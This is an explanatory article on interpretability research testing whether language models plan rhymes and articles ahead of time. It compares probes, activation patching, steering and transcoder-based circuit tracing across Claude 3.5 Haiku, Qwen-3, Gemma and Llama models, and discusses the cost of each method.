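### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The couplet about the carrot is the best-known evidence for planning in a language model. In the attribution graph for "rabbit", important features were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line, six words later. Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation, in which features for sound and meaning combine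 at the end of the line to promote "rabbit".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

The researchers first suppressed and injected features for planned words and rhymes at the line break, which strongly affected the probabilities of the final word. To test whether position mattered, they then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one prompt token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. A general push towards "green" would have depended less on position, so the result supports the idea that computation at later tokens uses the planned word represented at the line break.

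They also examined the words before the rhyme. In a graph for "like", the fourth word of the line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used a different construction and could finish with "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the strongest evidence for planning, because a word the model had not yet written affected the words leading up to it.

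Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and the rest of the line usually suited the new ending. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injection had overridden the rhyme. The 70% figure measures how well a forced plan can control a line, and is weaker evidence of how often Haiku plans on its own. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence of that, because "habit" was already active as a candidate and the researchers only had to suppress "rabbit". In one published sample, the "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

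### An effect on the word and on the words before it

Hanna and Ameisen turned this combination of results into a criterion. By their definition, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later, and not just as the very next token.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write a context that prepares for it.

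In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the token "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition but not the second, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on rhyming couplets and on simpler tasks that require planning only one word ahead. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant".

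| Qwen-3 model | Choosing "a" or "an" | Rhyming couplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always chooses "a" | Rhymes less often than the larger models |
| 4B and 8B | Chooses "an" in some of the cases that need it | In the 8B model, steering changes the rhyme, with little sign of preparation |
| 14B | Correct in over 80% of the cases that need "an" | Steering changes the rhyme, with little sign of preparation except in a few short phrases |

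The graphs for the "an" cases contained features for the planned noun that were active before the article. When the researchers set these features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. The changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

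The "accountant" feature might affect the score of "an" directly rather than through other features. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all the other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker. Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. That seems less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning features. On those questions, models below 14B could do the arithmetic but still made agreement errors such as "there are 1 dog".

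On couplets, the graphs mostly showed the larger models looking up the rhyme late. Near the end of the second line, features for the approaching line ending cause attention heads to read the sound of the first line's last word. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14B model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. This is forward planning by the paper's definition.

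The test for backward planning compared two versions of the second line without its last word, one written normally and the other written under steering toward a new rhyme. If steering had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after the steered version. Steering did change the words before the rhyme, but with the steering still on, the models were about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version. In a few couplets, Qwen-3 14B did have a feature for saying "night" that was active before the phrase "in the night", which may be planning over a shorter distance.

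### The same question in other models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they computed the average difference in activity between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

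An effect at the last word isn't by itself evidence of planning. Suppose the first line ends in "fright". A model that doesn't use this word until the end of the second line, and only then retrieves its sound, would also change its rhyme if the word were changed.

Maar and colleagues therefore added a regeneration test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In all the models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. For lines written under steering, it belonged to the rhyme family targeted by the steering at a similar rate. They conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan rhymes.

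This seems to conflict with the couplet results for Qwen-3, but the tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model already had the rhyme and gained little from a well-prepared second line. With the first line removed, any help in producing the rhyme has to come from the second. In the regeneration test, though, a vector computed from lines ending in "night" and "light" might also push the poem towards the subject of darkness, making "night" a more likely ending for reasons unrelated to rhyme. Steering with lines about the night that end in other sounds would control for this.

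In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and patches to study rhyming couplets. Their probes predicted the rhyme word the model later wrote. In three model families, the advantage of a probe at the line break over one at the next token grew with model size, rising in Gemma 3 from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. On a separate set of prompts, they patched in activity from a first line with a different last word, such as "fear" in place of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

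| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

These figures come from patching all layers at once. The other ten models scored 7% or less at the line break. So in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the rhyme was readable at the line break, but changing the activity there had almost no effect.

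A redundant copy of the rhyme at the last word could hide a real use of the line break, but Ma and Rui's single-layer patches make this less likely. By the late layers, the line break has presumably already received the old rhyme, so a late patch at the last word leaves the copy at the line break in place. These late patches still changed the rhyme in both models, so that copy evidently has little influence.

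In Gemma 3 27B, the effect moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the line break at the best single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui found five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, that seem to carry the information across. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word did almost nothing, but patching all five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Path patching, which changed only what these heads had read from the last word, raised this to 57%. Patching random sets of heads or MLP layers had no effect. The sample was only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%.

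Maar and colleagues traced the later half of the route in Gemma 2 9B. Throughout the second line, two attention heads read from the first line's last word and the line break. In four couplets, giving only these heads the outputs they had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. Neither group of researchers needed a transcoder to find these heads.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used transcoder features to steer Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Steering worked at only one position, the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. In one poem it raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46. An effect at that position shows that steering can change the next word, which need not involve planning. The results at first looked like a replication of the rabbit experiment, but Jacopin corrected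 that claim in July 2026, after further experiments in which the line break had no effect in these models.

Jacopin also tried six other methods of changing the rhyme, and all failed. Several injected transcoder features chosen by different rules, and one replaced the whole residual stream at the last token. The first version of the paper concluded that transcoders were necessary, but Maar and colleagues changed rhymes in the same model families by adding a simple vector at the end of the first line. The revised paper limits the claim to the six methods tested.

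Across these studies, the line break affects the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but barely affects it in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Size alone can't explain that pattern, and nobody has yet identified the difference in architecture or training that explains it.

### Options that the model did not choose

Haiku represented "habit" as an option but didn't write it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proposes a framework for studying such alternatives. It separates three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model's activity contains information about a possible future, that the model actively computes that future while deciding, and that the information affects the decision.

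Sion's own experiments show how easily a probe can get the right answer without detecting what it was meant to detect. Sion wanted to read out a path that the model could have taken in a small symbolic world but hadn't. In one version, a probe could identify the option the model had chosen and then get the remaining one by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of worlds with the same choice and the same two unchosen options, B and C, where B leads onwards in one world and C in the other. A decoder that relies only on the choice and the options gives the same answer in both worlds, so it can't be right more than half the time.

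In this version, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model lacked information about the other path, since a different probe, layer or task might have revealed it. The evidence for "habit" is stronger, because suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write "habit" instead.

### A study that combines the methods

To see how the steps combine, suppose the model answers the invented breakfast question with "You could make a menemen" for the Turkish user and "You could make an omelette" for a French user. Does it choose the dish before it writes "a" or "an"?

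**Probe.** The researcher trains probes at the end of the question to predict which dish the model will recommend, using conversations with many users and wordings. Nationality predicts the dish, so a probe could succeed by reading only "Turkish". The data should therefore include Turkish users to whom the model recommends an omelette. The baseline is a second predictor given only the conversation text, as in the study of story events. At this stage, the probes only narrow down the tokens and layers to examine.

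The next step is to trace a few answers. A graph for "menemen" would show how the model reached the dish, but the researcher also needs a graph for the article before it, because only that one can show a planned dish affecting an earlier word. If the graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a second one built with per-layer transcoders would be useful, since *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that cross-layer transcoders can turn a circuit with several steps into a shallow one.

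Before intervening, the researcher writes down what should happen, at which token and at what strength, and which results would count against the plan. Sion also recommends stating in advance the strongest claim a positive result would allow. Replacing "menemen" with "omelette" at the end of the question should change the article to "an" and then change the dish. Replacing it with "pancake" should change the dish but leave the article as "a". An intervention that merely disturbed the choice of article would fail the second prediction.

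The researcher then intervenes in the original model, at strengths within the natural range. As controls, the researcher makes the same change at other tokens, tries random directions of the same size, and inserts activity from an unrelated prompt. Ma and Rui's unrelated prompt, a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme. The researcher can also force the original article "a" and check whether the model still switches to an omelette. If it does, the plan affects the dish by a route that doesn't depend on the article. Removing the plan without inserting another tests whether the plan was necessary.

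The results can come out in several combinations, and they support different conclusions.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe fails | No linear code of this kind at this token and layer | Other tokens, layers or codes | Unchosen paths in Sion's worlds |
| Readable, but changing it has no effect | The information is present in a convenient form | Whether a second copy hides its use | The line break in Llama 3.1 70B |
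| Changing it has an effect, but there is no traced path | The output can depend on it | The steps, and whether the model normally takes them | Rhyme steering in most of the 23 models |
| Traced path, but no effect | Little; the graph may be wrong | Whether another mechanism compensated | "Unknown name" features for Michael Jordan |
| Changes the later word, but the words before it don't prepare for it any better | Forward planning | Whether the test could have detected preparation | Couplets in Qwen-3 14B |
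| Readable, traced and effective, including on earlier words | Planning on these prompts, by roughly the traced steps | How common it is, and what other routes exist | "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Lindsey and colleagues used the activation of the transcoder feature for "rabbit", rather than a separately trained probe, to tell whether the planned word was present at the line break.

### What each step costs

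Probes need little computation, but linear probes can be large. Ma and Rui's probe had one weight for every pair of a hidden dimension and a vocabulary token, or about 1.4 billion weights for Gemma 3 27B, yet they needed only 1,000 couplets to train it.

Patching takes more runs but no training. Ma and Rui sampled 20 completions for each combination of prompt pair, layer and token. With five prompt pairs, 62 layers and two tokens, that makes 12,400 short completions for Gemma 3 27B. They estimate that checking the result with steering vectors took 10 to 100 times as much data.

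The large cost in circuit tracing is training a cross-layer transcoder, which has to be done before the first graph can be made. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, training takes an estimated 210 H100 hours, or about $630 at an assumed $3 an hour. For the 9-billion-parameter version, it takes an estimated 3,800 hours, or about $11,500. Maar and colleagues give this expense as one reason for using simpler methods.

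If someone else has already trained the transcoders, the work takes much less computing. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments take around one day on a single H200, a chip with more memory than the H100, though they recommend 3 terabytes of disk space. The main limit is then probably people's time. One estimate is that an experienced user needs two hours to interpret each graph, so interpreting graphs for 100 couplets would take 200 hours.

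### Starting from a graph or from a hypothesis

The rabbit case is a good argument for using graphs despite these drawbacks. Lindsey and colleagues began by assuming that Haiku improvised its rhyme, and the graph led them to drop that assumption, which illustrates why Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath value graphs as a source of hypotheses. Someone using a probe might have guessed that the model plans its rhymes, and might even have thought to look at the line break. They would have been much less likely to train a probe for "habit", which never appears in the couplet, or to look for a link from "rabbit" to "like".

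Starting with a hypothesis also has advantages. Graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and people who examine hundreds of features without a fixed question have many chances to find a pattern that looks like a plan. With a hypothesis, researchers can choose the controls and sample size beforehand. A hypothesis also makes it practical to compare models. Once the Haiku study had suggested that the line break mattered, Maar and colleagues could test the idea in 23 models, and Ma and Rui could show that it fails in most of theirs, which graphs of Haiku alone could not have revealed.

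But a hypothesis can also determine how researchers interpret a result. Jacopin was looking for a "planning site" and at first applied the term to the last token before the rhyme. Patching the line break has no effect in a Qwen-3 model, but that null result doesn't show how the model rhymes instead. Hanna and Ameisen learned how from their graphs, which show the model reading the sound of the first line again near the end of the second.
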